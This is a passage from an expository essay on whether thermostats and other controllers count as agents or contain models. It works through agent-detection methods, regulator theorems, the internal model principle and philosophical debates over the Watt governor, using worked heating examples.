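These results support the objection that the verdict depends on the language of description. Orseau and colleagues accept that it does, and they call the verdict a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

They also describe a more general version, in which a device whose description is ℓ bits long on some universal computer has weight 2^−ℓ. Switching to another computer changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two. For a chess computer, that amount is probably small compared with the difference in length between a description of its circuits and a description of its goal. For a thermostat, both descriptions are a few words long, so the choice of computer could determine which is shorter. Dennett's claim that the pattern is objective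 is therefore more convincing for complicated systems than for the thermostat.

The general version also allows a device description made up of a goal and a program that works out how to pursue it, so an agent description can beat the best device description only by a limited margin. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computing time, but then everything may look like an agent, because agents' planning is not penalised. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. Whether a thermostat counts as an agent could easily depend on the size of that penalty.

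A second objection is that some systems optimise by accident. If someone filled in the thermostat's table by tossing coins, it would match one of the setpoints with probability 3/8 for three readings, and about 1 in 52,000 for twenty. The method would treat such a lucky table the same as one an engineer had designed. Dennett would accept this, since for him a believer is a system that the strategy predicts well, and the lucky table would keep the room at its setpoint just as reliably. Anyone who thinks a system's history matters needs a criterion based on more than behaviour.

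Replacing the heater with a cooler can still separate a thermostat from an agent that learns. The agents in Orseau and colleagues' general theory can learn about their environment, so, like a person, they would eventually stop switching the cooler on in a cold room. The thermostat and the lucky table would keep switching it on. If the agent list contained only learners, this behaviour would be evidence that the system is a device.

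A system with so few outputs also offers little to compress. With three readings, specifying a table takes 3 bits and specifying a setpoint takes about 1.6, a saving too small to matter once one counts the bits needed to explain the code. With twenty readings the saving is nearly 16 bits, but only for an observer who has seen all twenty.

A thermostat that works well prevents most possible temperature readings from occurring. Suppose the possible readings run from 10°C to 29°C, and an observer has seen the heater on at 19°C and off at 20°C and 21°C. One table in eight fits these observations, but only one goal in twenty does, so the agent description has a probability of 0.29. Years of the same three readings would not change this, because the remaining tables already predict them perfectly. To learn more, the observer would have to let the room leave its usual temperature range. Seeing the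 heater on at 18°C and 17°C, for example, would raise the probability to 0.62.

### Every system has an interpretation

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) pose a more general challenge in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They assume that an observer knows a system's whole policy, including how it would respond to inputs it has never received. Without considering the real environment, the observer looks for an imagined one with a success signal that the system cannot see. If the policy maximises the probability of at least one success there, the observer may treat the system as believing that it is in that environment and wanting that success.

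Requiring a system to succeed at least once suits a torpedo better than a thermostat, as does the 1943 definition of a goal. But one could define success as a whole night without a cold spell, and McGregor and colleagues mention extending the framework to rewards.

They find that every system has some interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. For instance, any policy is optimal in an environment where success is certain whatever the system does. One might hope to exclude such cases by requiring an environment in which the system's policy is the only best one. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems that meet this requirement are the deterministic ones:

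- If a policy is random, it is a mixture of deterministic policies. When the mixture is optimal, so are they, and it cannot be the only best policy.
- If a policy is deterministic, one can imagine an environment in which any departure from it destroys all chance of success.

A lectern that always stays put therefore qualifies, as does a thermostat with a fixed rule. McGregor and colleagues call this a no-go theorem of sorts and a challenge for methods like Orseau and colleagues'. In their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether one can tell agents from non-agents by behaviour even in principle.

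The thermostat calculation illustrates the problem the theorem raises. For each of the 2ⁿ tables, one can invent a goal that only that table achieves. If the agent list contains only these invented goals, every table has a probability of one half, including a table that calls for heat only at odd-numbered temperatures. If half the agents' weight instead stays on the setpoint goals, then with twenty readings the odd-numbered table's probability falls to one third, while the thermostat's returns to above 0.9999. Weights can therefore favour some interpretations, but one needs a reason for choosing those weights.

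McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework does not yet provide a way to tell which interpretations are better. They suspect that the solution is bounded rationality, which means judging a system only against others with the same limits. Such limits can change which policies are best. Suppose a driver with no memory must take the second of two identical exits. He fails if he always exits or always drives on, but tossing a coin at each exit gives him a one-in-four chance of success, which is the best he can do. Similarly, a thermostat that is a poor agent compared with a predictive controller might be a good one among systems with a single bit of memory.

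The ascribed beliefs should also change sensibly over time, but here the framework gives an odd result. Suppose a system succeeds on its first step nine times out of ten but cannot tell whether it has. If it has succeeded, only action A would bring another success, and if it has failed, only action B would bring a first one. An outside observer would bet nine to one that A is the action that works. But the best policy is to do B, because a second success adds nothing. One can still describe the system as updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but only as one that always assumes it has not succeeded yet.

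All of this concerns only behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) instead uses interpretation maps, which assign a belief to each internal state. The assigned beliefs must follow Bayes' rule as inputs arrive.

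## What the regulator theorems prove

Some accounts reserve agency for systems that contain a model of their surroundings. Several theorems seem to show that any good enough controller must contain one. If they applied to thermostats, a thermostat would meet this condition just by regulating temperature well. Whether they apply depends on their assumptions about the controller and their definitions of a model, which differ from theorem to theorem.

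### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to prove that model-making is a necessary part of regulation. They use three variables. S is the state of the system that needs regulating, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. For a heated house, S could be the weather, R the heating and Z the indoor temperature.

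By their definition, a good regulator makes the entropy of Z as small as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes are spread:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and one bit if two outcomes are equally likely. Unlike an average error, it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. But it does not depend on which outcome occurs. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) repeats an earlier primer's example of a thermostat that reliably brings a room to 350°F, which counts as very good regulation by the entropy measure.

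To see how the proof works, suppose a house has a gas heater and an electric heater. On cold, still days they warm the house equally well, but on windy days much of the gas heater's warmth escapes up the flue.

| Response | Mild day | Cold, still day | Cold, windy day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heaters off | 20°C | 15°C | 13°C |
| Gas heater | 25°C | 20°C | 17°C |
| Electric heater | 25°C | 20°C | 20°C |

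Suppose the three kinds of day are equally common. A regulator uses the electric heater on every cold day, but on mild days it tosses a coin between leaving both heaters off and using the gas heater. The house is at 20°C on five days in six and at 25°C on the sixth, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy, so the regulator would do better to leave the heaters off on every mild day, which would reduce the entropy to zero.

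Conant and Ashby's lemma generalises this step. If an optimal regulator responds to the same state in two different ways, both responses must lead to the same outcome. Otherwise, always choosing the response with the more common outcome would lower the entropy.

On cold, still days, gas and electricity both give 20°C, so a regulator can choose between them by coin toss without doing any harm. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. If it always picks the same heater on those days, it has one definite response to each kind of day, so R is a function of S. The theorem states that the simplest of the best regulators have this property. Conant and Ashby describe such a regulator as a model of the system because each state of the system maps to one of the regulator's responses.

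The proof supports a much weaker claim than the paper's title. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, notes that the proof shows only that if a good regulator exists, some good regulator is a function of S. The regulator that tosses a coin on still days is just as good. "Simplest" here means only "without randomness", and a device without randomness might be harder to build.

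A function can also give the same output for every input. If the house stood in a place with no mild days, an electric heater that ran all the time would keep it at 20°C. The heater would have no sensor or switch, but its response would be a constant function of the weather, so it would qualify as a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object to the theorem on this ground in *General agents contain world models*. They do not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence that an agent has a model of its environment.

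### Sensing the weather and sensing the room

*A Straightforward Explanation* uses the thermostat as its typical regulator, but the one it describes measures the outdoor temperature. An ordinary thermostat measures the room temperature, so it cannot respond to a cold spell until the room has begun to cool.

Conant and Ashby distinguish cause-controlled regulators, which get their information directly from the source of the disturbance, from error-controlled regulators, which get it through the system they regulate. A cow has both kinds of control. When its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because the outcome has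 to vary before the regulator can respond, so the outcome's entropy cannot reach zero.

After this, they mainly consider cause control, but they claim that the theorem applies to both arrangements. Whether it applies to the thermostat depends on what S includes. If S is the weather, the thermostat's output is not a function of S, because the heater in the example room still cycles on and off when the temperature outside stays at 0°C.

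If S is instead the sensor reading together with whether the heater was already running, the thermostat's output is a function of S. The output of a thermostat wired backwards is also a function of S, so a thermostat can count as a "model" of the room by this standard and still regulate it as badly as possible.

The proof also assumes that the regulator's responses do not change how often each state of S occurs. This is reasonable for the weather, which the heater can't affect. The room's temperature, however, depends on what the heater did an hour ago, so changing the response to one temperature changes how often the others occur. The step that improves one response at a time then no longer works as written.

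A cause-controlled regulator for the example room would have an outdoor sensor and follow the rule u = 0.04(20 − T_out). The heater then supplies exactly the heat the room loses at 20°C, so a room that starts at 20°C stays there. In theory, this is better than any thermostat. But the factor 0.04 is correct only for this room. If a builder removes some insulation and the heat loss rises to 0.24 kW per degree, the room settles at 16.7°C when it is 0°C outside. A thermostat would keep the room between 19°C and 21°C by running the heater for longer. Cause control is therefore better than error control only if the designer knew the plant and the plant has not changed.

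### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) calls the original paper's title and summary possibly the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He first makes two modest changes to the theorem's setup. The regulator receives data X from which it can estimate S, instead of observing S directly, and it maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The response of the simplest optimal regulator then depends only on the probabilities of the states of S given X. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends this line of work to cases where chance also affects the outcome.

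These versions show only that the regulator behaves as if it had estimated S. It might contain nothing but a table that lists a response for every X. To prove that the estimate must exist inside the regulator, Wentworth gives it information in two rounds. It first receives X and stores a summary M. It then receives Y, which determines the task, and chooses its response from M and Y. The proof requires four conditions:

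- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- It needs information from the first round when it makes its decision in the second.
- M contains as little information as those decisions allow.
- The tasks vary enough. If two values of X give different probabilities for S, at least one task calls for different decisions after them.

Under these conditions, M corresponds exactly to the probability distribution over S given X.

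Suppose a device records signs of frost during the day, and its owner asks in the evening whether to drain the garden pipes. The signs may indicate a 10, 30 or 70 per cent chance of frost. If draining the pipes is worthwhile only above 50 per cent, the device needs to store just one bit, because it can treat 10 and 30 per cent alike. But if the owner might instead ask whether to bring in the seedlings, which is worthwhile above 20 per cent, the device has to store 10 and 30 per cent as different values. With enough possible questions, it has to store the probability itself to answer them all correctly, but it doesn't need to store anything more.

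This is a much better result about models because it concerns what the regulator stores and gives a reason for storing it. But the thermostat doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Turning the dial changes the thermostat's task, but the thermostat can read the temperature again afterwards, so it doesn't need to have kept any earlier reading. The one bit it stores doesn't summarize evidence about the weather or the room.

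### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a different theorem, the internal model principle, which applies to controllers that respond to error. Francis and Wonham published a version for linear systems in 1976. Wonham's *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018) gives a more general version that uses only sets and functions. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reviews the principle's use in all three fields.

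The reasoning is easiest to follow for a controller with an integral term. Suppose the controller's only input is the error e, and the room has been at exactly 20°C for hours, so e is zero. To keep it there, the heater must run harder the colder it is outside. The input is zero whatever the weather, so the difference must come from something stored in the controller. The stored value also has to stay the same while the error is zero. An integral term provides such a value, x, which follows the equation:

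dx/dt = ki e

When e is zero, this becomes dx/dt = 0, and a constant outdoor temperature follows the same equation.

Now suppose the outdoor temperature varies as a sine wave, rising to 4°C and falling to −4°C once a day. To hold the room at exactly 20°C, the heater setting must follow a sine wave between 0.64 and 0.96, again with no error to guide it. The integral term can supply the average of 0.80, but not the variation. For that, the controller needs a part that keeps oscillating once a day when the error is zero:

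d²x/dt² = −ω²x

Here ω is 2π/24 per hour. The daily variation in the weather follows the same equation. Past errors set the size and timing of the controller's oscillation, which then continues without further errors.

A controller can regulate almost perfectly without the oscillator. With kp = 1 and ki = 0.5 per hour, a proportional-integral controller would keep the room within about 0.08°C of 20°C. Raising the gains would reduce the variation further but never remove it. The theorem therefore applies only to controllers that eliminate the error completely.

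Wonham calls the source of the disturbances and target signals the exosystem. He makes four assumptions, which Thobani also explains in words:

1. **Internal stability:** in the long run, the state of the exosystem determines the states of the controller and the plant.
2. **Detectability:** while regulation is perfect, the sequence of controller states is enough to work out which state the exosystem started in.
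3. **Perfect regulation:** the system eventually reaches a target set, normally the states with zero error, and stays in it.
4. **Error feedback:** while the system is in the target set, the controller's next state depends only on its current state.

From these assumptions, Wonham proves that the controller follows a rule of its own that copies the exosystem's rule, with a different controller state for each exosystem state. If two exosystem states shared a controller state, then with no error the controller would go through the same sequence of states in both cases. Its states could not be used to distinguish the two cases, which contradicts detectability. For example, if the weather repeated a three-day cycle and each day needed a different heater setting, an error-free controller would need at least three states. Wonham cites the river pilot who taught Mark Twain to steer by the shape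 of the river in his head, whatever he saw in front of him.

In another version, Wonham derives error feedback instead of assuming it. He requires regulation to stay perfect when the exosystem, the controller and the plant vary over a wide enough range, and shows that the controller then needs both error feedback and an internal model. Perfect regulation alone does not require error feedback. The rule with the outdoor sensor keeps the example room at exactly 20°C without measuring the error, but it stops working when the insulation changes.

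### A model of the weather, not the room

In the internal model principle, the controller contains a model of the exosystem (whatever produces the disturbances), not of the plant (the system being controlled). The integral term, for example, holds no information about the room's heat capacity. Even the copy of the exosystem may not be a real model, since Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension spring would meet the same criteria.

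The controller with a Kalman filter and optimal feedback has an equation for the room but no integral term, so if the outdoor temperature falls from 0°C to −2°C and stays there, it does not bring the room back to exactly 20°C. Its model of the plant is not the kind of model the principle requires. A proportional-integral controller has the required kind, even though it has no model of the plant. A condition for agency that mentions "an internal model" therefore has to specify what is being modeled.

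The on-off thermostat does not satisfy Wonham's assumptions. If the target is exactly 20°C, regulation is never perfect, because the room keeps moving between 19°C and 21°C. If the target is the whole band, the room stays within it, but the error-feedback assumption fails, because the thermostat switches when the reading reaches the edge of the band, so its next state depends on the room as well as its own current state. Internal stability fails too, because the heater keeps switching on and off even in constant weather.

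The principle therefore gives no reason to believe that the thermostat contains a model, but it does not show that the thermostat lacks one. Wonham suggests that someone could develop a version for bang-bang control and leaves adaptation and learning as open questions.

A purely proportional controller also falls outside the theorem, because it leaves the room at 19.23°C. Adding an integral term brings it within the theorem's scope when the disturbance is constant. Anyone who used the principle to define agency would have to explain why removing the last 0.77°C of error should make a controller an agent.

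### Extracting a model from a capable agent

Richens and colleagues require an agent to be good at many tasks rather than perfect at one. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two possible actions. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step, or eventually. They arrange simple goals in sequences and combine sequences with "or". The depth of a sequence is the number of simple goals in it.

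The theorem allows the agent to make mistakes. An agent with failure rate δ has at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's chance of achieving any goal up to depth n. A world model here means an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, and the theorem shows that one can calculate such a model from the agent's policy alone.

Suppose an igniter lights a boiler with an unknown probability p, and an observer wants to find p by questioning an agent that is good at operating the boiler. The procedure is roughly this:

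1. Give the agent a choice between two goals. For both, it must try the igniter n times, starting with the boiler unlit each time. To achieve the first goal, the boiler must light at most r times, and to achieve the second, more than r times.
2. Find out from the agent's choice of action which goal it pursues.
3. Increase r from 0 to n, and note when the agent switches from the second goal to the first.

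The best possible agent pursues whichever goal is more likely to succeed, so it switches when r reaches the median number of successes. If p is 0.7 and n is 10, it switches at r = 7. An observer who does not know p can infer from this switch that p is between about 0.65 and 0.74. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

In general, if p̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies:

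|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 at depth 10, 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. At depth 1,000, even an agent that might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent would reveal p to within about 0.065. Rare transitions are harder to learn about, because the error can be large compared with their probability.

The formula gives no useful limit when n is 1. Richens and colleagues prove separately that this reflects a real difference between agents. If an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve at the next step, no procedure can derive a useful limit on the transition probabilities from its policy. To achieve such a goal, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that is.

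The researchers also tested a simplified procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's requirement. Even so, the average error of the extracted models fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance can be enough to extract a fairly accurate model, although the environment was small and artificial.

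The original theorem assumes the agent sees the whole state and chooses its actions without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions and shows that goals combining only two alternatives are enough for the result to hold.

The result does not apply to the thermostat, mainly because the thermostat's goals vary so little. A user can set only the temperature to hold and cannot ask the thermostat to choose between two courses of action. The thermostat responds only to the current gap between the reading and the setpoint. Its task may still have great depth, since keeping a room at 20°C all night could be described as a long sequence of goals, one for each minute.

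A thermostat's policy would be the same in a room that lost heat twice as fast, so examining the policy could not reveal which room the thermostat was in. At most, the policy reflects the fact that the heater warms the room, and whoever designed or wired the thermostat built that in.

An observer could learn more from a predictive controller. The theorem does not strictly cover the example room, because its temperature varies continuously, but similar reasoning applies. The best time for the controller to start preheating before a very cold night depends on how fast the room loses heat. By varying the forecast and the setpoint, an observer could work out what rate of heat loss the controller assumes. If a builder had since removed some insulation, the observer would recover the old rate. Richens and colleagues allow for this with a version of the theorem in which the agent performs well according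 to its own model. The procedure then recovers that model, which may not match the real environment.

Richens and colleagues also caution that the theorem proves only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, use a weaker sense of "model". They argue that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at regulation as having a model, and this might apply even to the thermostat.

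## When an inner state counts as a model

Under the regulator theorems, a controller contains a model if its states correspond in the right way to the states of something else. Even a heater that never switches off can meet the weakest of these definitions, so philosophers have looked for a further condition. Much of their debate has been about the centrifugal governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine.

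### The arms of the Watt governor

A steam engine speeds up when its load gets lighter or its fire burns hotter. James Watt's governor corrects this. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, and two hinged arms with metal balls hang from the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage then partly closes the steam valve, and the engine slows. When it runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

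At a steady speed, the angle θ between the arms and the vertical obeys:

cos θ = g / (lΩ²)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and Ω is the spindle's rate of rotation. Arms half a metre long hang at about 52° at 54 turns a minute, 60° at 60 turns and 66° at 66 turns. It is natural to say that the angle represents the speed.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the angle of the arms in Watt's governor does not represent the engine's speed. He hoped to show that brains, too, could work without representations. He described an imaginary computational governor that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a change to the valve, makes the change and starts again. Watt's governor has no such steps, because the arms and the engine continuously affect each other.

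The philosopher William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), answered van Gelder's four arguments:

- **Explanations of the governor never mention representations.** Bechtel replies that they rely on the idea without using the word, since they say that the arms rise with the speed and that the valve closes as the arms rise.
- **A correlation between angle and speed is not enough for representation.** Bechtel agrees. Something must also use the angle because of what it indicates, and the valve mechanism does.
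- **There isn't even a proper correlation, because the arms lag behind the engine.** If the speed jumps from 60 to 66 turns a minute, the arms are still near 60° for a moment. Bechtel answers that a representation can be out of date or wrong.
- **Angle and speed determine each other at every moment, which is too subtle a relation to call representation.** Bechtel sees no reason why one thing cannot stand in for another while also affecting it.

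On Bechtel's account, a representation carries information about something for a user, which acts on that information. A representation's function matters more than its record of success. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan of a radiation detector whose alarms have all been false because there has never been a leak. The alarms still represent leaks because people built the device to detect them. Likewise, Watt added the governor's arms because the flywheel's speed could not move the valve directly, and the arms turned that speed into a movement that could.

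This explains well why the governor has arms. But it may not add anything to an explanation of how the governor runs once we have the equations for the arms and the engine, so van Gelder's first argument still has some force.

*Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) traces most of the discomfort with Bechtel's view to the fact that the governor's parts all act on each other by force. The flywheel turns the arms, and the arms push the valve. In this respect, a thermostat is a better candidate for having a representation. The air bends a metal strip, the strip closes a contact, and the furnace then releases far more energy than the strip could supply. By Bechtel's standard, the bend of the strip represents the air temperature, and the switch uses that representation.

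Bechtel calls such representations very low-level and distinguishes them from concepts and diagrams, which people can use to reason about absent things. A representation of the present temperature is also much less than a model, which should indicate how the temperature will change or what would happen if the heater were off.

### Being a model and having one

One can nevertheless describe the governor as if it had a model of the engine. In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) did so using active inference, a theory in which perception and action both reduce the error in a system's predictions. They wrote down a model of a steam engine for the governor and derived equations in which the governor "perceives" and "acts" in this sense. In their view, the model is part of an observer's description, and since virtually any system can be described this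 way, the theory may explain little about cognition.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) proposes a distinction between being a model and having one. To an outside observer, the governor is a model of its surroundings, but it has no model with which to make inferences. A nervous system that uses a model to predict its sensory input does have one. As a practical test, the paper suggests that the hypothesis that a system has a model is warranted if it leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made without it.

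The test distinguishes the example room's predictive controller from its on-off thermostat. If we assume the predictive controller has a fixed model of the room, we can predict that it will preheat at the wrong time after a builder removes some insulation. Assuming the thermostat has a model adds no new prediction, because the rule "on at 19°C, off at 21°C" already describes everything it does.

### A spring that matches the ground

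Thobani objects that the internal model principle is too permissive. His counterexample is a bicycle with a front suspension spring. The spring is the controller, the frame is the plant, and the ground under the front wheel is the source of disturbances. Regulation is perfect when the ground is level and the frame stays still.

He supposes that each change in the ground's height is half the previous one, until the changes are so small that the ground becomes level. A rise of 0.8 is followed by rises of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and then by flat ground. Each height compresses the spring to a different length, so the spring's states match the ground's one to one and follow a rule that mirrors the ground's rule, as the principle requires of an internal model.

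Thobani gives two reasons for denying that the spring is a model of the ground. First, the spring does not use its match with the ground to determine its behavior, since the match is a by-product of the ground pushing on it. Second, no one could use the spring to find out what the ground is like further on, because all the information it carries about the ground comes from the ground at that moment.

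One could amend the principle to require that the disturbances stop affecting the controller once regulation is perfect. Thobani responds with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock permanently up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. The rock's position therefore shows whether the first wave was high or low, and its radioactive emissions serve as a clock. Together, these are enough to work out the height of every later wave. One can then group the rock's states into "high" and "low" so that they match the waves, even though the waves no longer touch it.

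Thobani argues that nobody could use this grouping to predict the waves without an endless list of the clock's states. That seems too strong for waves that simply alternate, because someone counting the clock's ticks would only need to know whether the count was odd or even. His better reason is that the rock does nothing with the correspondence.

Thobani thinks the principle leaves out representation that something uses. The variables in a genuine model yield predictions that represent variables in the target system, and a controller or a person can use those predictions in a way that helps explain success at some task. He also considers whether a model must be able to run offline, without input from its target. He thinks complete independence would be a strong requirement and that a lesser degree might be enough.

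### The principle as a case of inference

Where Thobani wants a stronger definition, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, generalise the existing one. On their definition, one system models another if each state of the larger system maps to a state of the smaller one, no state of the smaller system is left over, and the two stay in step. For systems without inputs, where μ is the map, the last condition is:

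μ(next state of the larger system) = next state of the smaller system from μ(current state)

Suppose the weather repeats a four-day cycle: cold and calm, mild and calm, cold and windy, mild and calm. A device that alternates between "cold" and "mild" is a model of this weather because it is always right about the cold, even though it leaves out the wind. A device with only the states "windy" and "calm" cannot be a model of it. Some calm days are followed by another calm day and others by a windy one, so "calm" has no definite next state.

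Baltieri and colleagues point out that the definition has trivial cases. If we treat a clock and the weather as a single system, the clock alone counts as a model of that system. But neither affects the other, so knowing the time reveals nothing about the weather.

Baltieri and colleagues then show that any internal model of the kind the principle describes can also be interpreted as performing Bayesian filtering, in which a system revises its beliefs about a hidden state as evidence arrives. Their version considers only which states are possible, not how probable they are. The filtering is very simple because the input never changes the beliefs. The Kalman filter in the example room adjusts its estimate with each new reading, but once an error-free controller with a daily oscillator has settled, the belief one ascribes to it changes through the day by its own rule, and no reading alters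 it. Baltieri and colleagues therefore regard Bayesian filtering as the more general notion of a model.

### Reading beliefs off a regulator

Virgo and colleagues drop the special assumptions of the internal model principle and prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model. The proof is short, and a toy thermostat can illustrate it. The room's temperature is a whole number of degrees, and at each step it rises by one if the heater is on and falls by one if it is off. The thermostat then reads the new temperature, switches the heater on at 19°C and off at 21°C, and otherwise leaves it as it is.

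The observer first chooses a **good set** G, the combinations of thermostat state and room temperature that count as success. Here, let G contain every combination with the room between 19°C and 21°C. The next choice is a **regulating set** R, which must lie inside G, contain at least one combination, and be impossible to leave: if the present combination is in R, so is the next one. Four combinations form such a set, and they follow one another in a cycle:

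(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19)

The thermostat counts as a good regulator because R exists. The **belief map** ψ then assigns to each thermostat state the temperatures that occur with it in R:

- ψ(on) = {19, 20}
- ψ(off) = {20, 21}

When the thermostat is on, the observer takes it to believe that the room is at 19°C or 20°C.

Virgo and colleagues also impose a consistency condition on how beliefs change. Suppose that a system in state x believes the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x). It acts and gets a reading s, which moves it to state x′. The condition requires ψ(x′) to include every state the environment could now be in, given the states in ψ(x), the system's action and the reading s. ψ(x′) may also include other states, since the system is allowed to forget.

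In the toy example, the thermostat is on and the believed temperatures are 19°C and 20°C, so after a step of heating the room must be at 20°C or 21°C. A reading of 20°C leaves 20°C as the only possibility. The thermostat stays on, but ψ(on) includes both 19°C and 20°C, so its state loses some of the available information. A reading of 21°C turns the thermostat off, and ψ(off) includes 21°C.

This works for any good regulator because a pair in R never leaves R. If an environment state y is in ψ(x), then the pair (x, y) is in R. The next pair, (x′, y′), is also in R, so y′ is in ψ(x′). The new belief therefore includes every possibility that the careful reasoner would keep. And since R lies inside G, the system's goal is met in every state it believes possible.

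These beliefs differ from the ones McCarthy ascribed to a thermostat. His thermostat believes at 19°C that the room is too cold, whereas this one always believes that the temperature is acceptable and acts to keep it so. If the room is at 15°C with the heater on, that belief is false, and the thermostat's beliefs rule out the next reading, 16°C. The consistency condition does not restrict what the thermostat may believe after such a reading.

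Some of these models are trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and succeeds just by existing. The theorem lets an observer credit it with a belief about its surroundings, but that belief never changes. They put a detective at the other extreme. She gathers clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left, and the beliefs that the theorem ascribes to her would reflect what she has found out. Virgo and colleagues describe the detective, but not the doorstop, as "intertwined" with her environment, and they leave a precise measure of this for later work. The toy thermostat is closer to the doorstop, since it has two beliefs, which overlap.

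The analysis depends on the observer's decisions about where the agent ends and its environment begins, what counts as success, and which regulating set explains it. If success means staying between 18°C and 22°C, the observer can keep the same four combinations or use a larger set of eight. With the larger set, the thermostat's belief when it is on becomes "between 18°C and 21°C", although the device has not changed. The definitions also treat the agent and the environment alike, apart from a technical choice about timing, so the observer could make the room the agent and say that at 19°C it believes the heater is on.

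Virgo and colleagues accept this. They hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, but that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. Their theorem assigns a model to every regulator, including the doorstop, so it cannot be used to show that having a model separates agents from other things.

### Three controllers compared

These disputes suggest four conditions for an inner state to count as a model: it corresponds to something outside the controller, the controller uses it, it can be wrong even when every part works, and it can represent conditions that the current input does not yet reflect. The table applies them to three controllers for the example room.

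| Condition | On-off switch: its one bit | Integral term: its running total | Predictive controller: its predicted temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponds to something outside | roughly, to the room's temperature | yes, to the heat the room needs, once settled | yes, to the room's temperature over the next 24 hours |
| The controller uses it | yes, to run the heater | yes, to set the heater | yes, to compare plans |
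| Can be wrong while every part works | only if it is about the room rather than the sensor | yes | yes |
| Runs ahead of current input | no | only by assuming no change | yes |

The running total represents the heat required from the heater, rather than the weather. It also corresponds to the weather when other conditions stay the same, since the heater's output settles at 0.80 when it is 0°C outside and at 0.88 when it is −2°C. But if someone leaves 400 watts of lamps on in the room at −2°C, the heater has to supply only 4 kW, and the output settles at 0.80 again. The total would then be wrong by two degrees as a measure of outdoor temperature, but still right as a measure of the heat required, which is how the controller uses it. Bechtel's emphasis on use therefore determines what the total represents, which correspondence alone could not do.

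The total can also be wrong by that standard even when the controller is working as designed. Just after the outdoor temperature drops from 0°C to −2°C, it still calls for 4 kW when the room needs 4.4 kW. After windup, it calls for too much heat.

Running ahead is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the sensor sticks at 20°C while it is 0°C outside. The on-off thermostat never switches again, so the room drifts towards 25°C if the heater was on, or 0°C if it was off. The integral controller registers no error and keeps the heater at 0.80, which is right only while the weather stays the same. If the outdoor temperature drops to −2°C, the room cools to 18°C. The controller's accumulated error reflects past conditions but contains nothing about how they might change. A controller with a daily oscillator does better because it would keep adjusting the heat for the usual warm afternoon and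 cold night.

With the same broken sensor, the predictive controller would use its forecast to raise the output to 0.88 and keep the room at 20°C. The rule with an outdoor sensor, u = 0.04(20 − T_out), would do the same, so this alone does not show that the predictive controller has a model. Unlike that rule, however, the predictive controller calculates the results of actions it never takes. If the room is at 20°C and it is 0°C outside, its equation gives 18.1°C after an hour with the heater off and 20.5°C after an hour at full power. The controller can compare these numbers, reject both plans and choose a setting in between. Its predictions represent the room's temperature and help to explain its success, so it also meets Thobani's requirement.

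People who design control systems commonly hold that the engineer needs a model and the device usually does not. The factor of 0.04 in the outdoor rule is an example. An engineer divided the room's heat loss by the heater's power to get 0.04, and the device only multiplies by that number. Engineers may also use what they know about how the room warms and cools to decide where to put a thermostat and how large a heater to buy. None of this puts a model inside the thermostat or shows that it would work better with one.

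A model helps when the device has to act before an error appears, as the predictive controller does when it preheats the room. But if engineers replaced that controller's planning with a table of precomputed answers, it would heat the room exactly as before without predicting temperatures or comparing plans. If agency required the controller to run a model itself, installing the table would end its agency without changing how it heats the room.

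## Definitions that count the thermostat as an agent

Requiring an agent to have an internal model makes agency depend on what happens inside the controller. Many computer scientists use broader definitions that mention only a system's inputs, outputs and sometimes its goals. These definitions treat a controller that plans the same as a table of precomputed answers, and most of them also count the thermostat as an agent.

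### Sensing and acting

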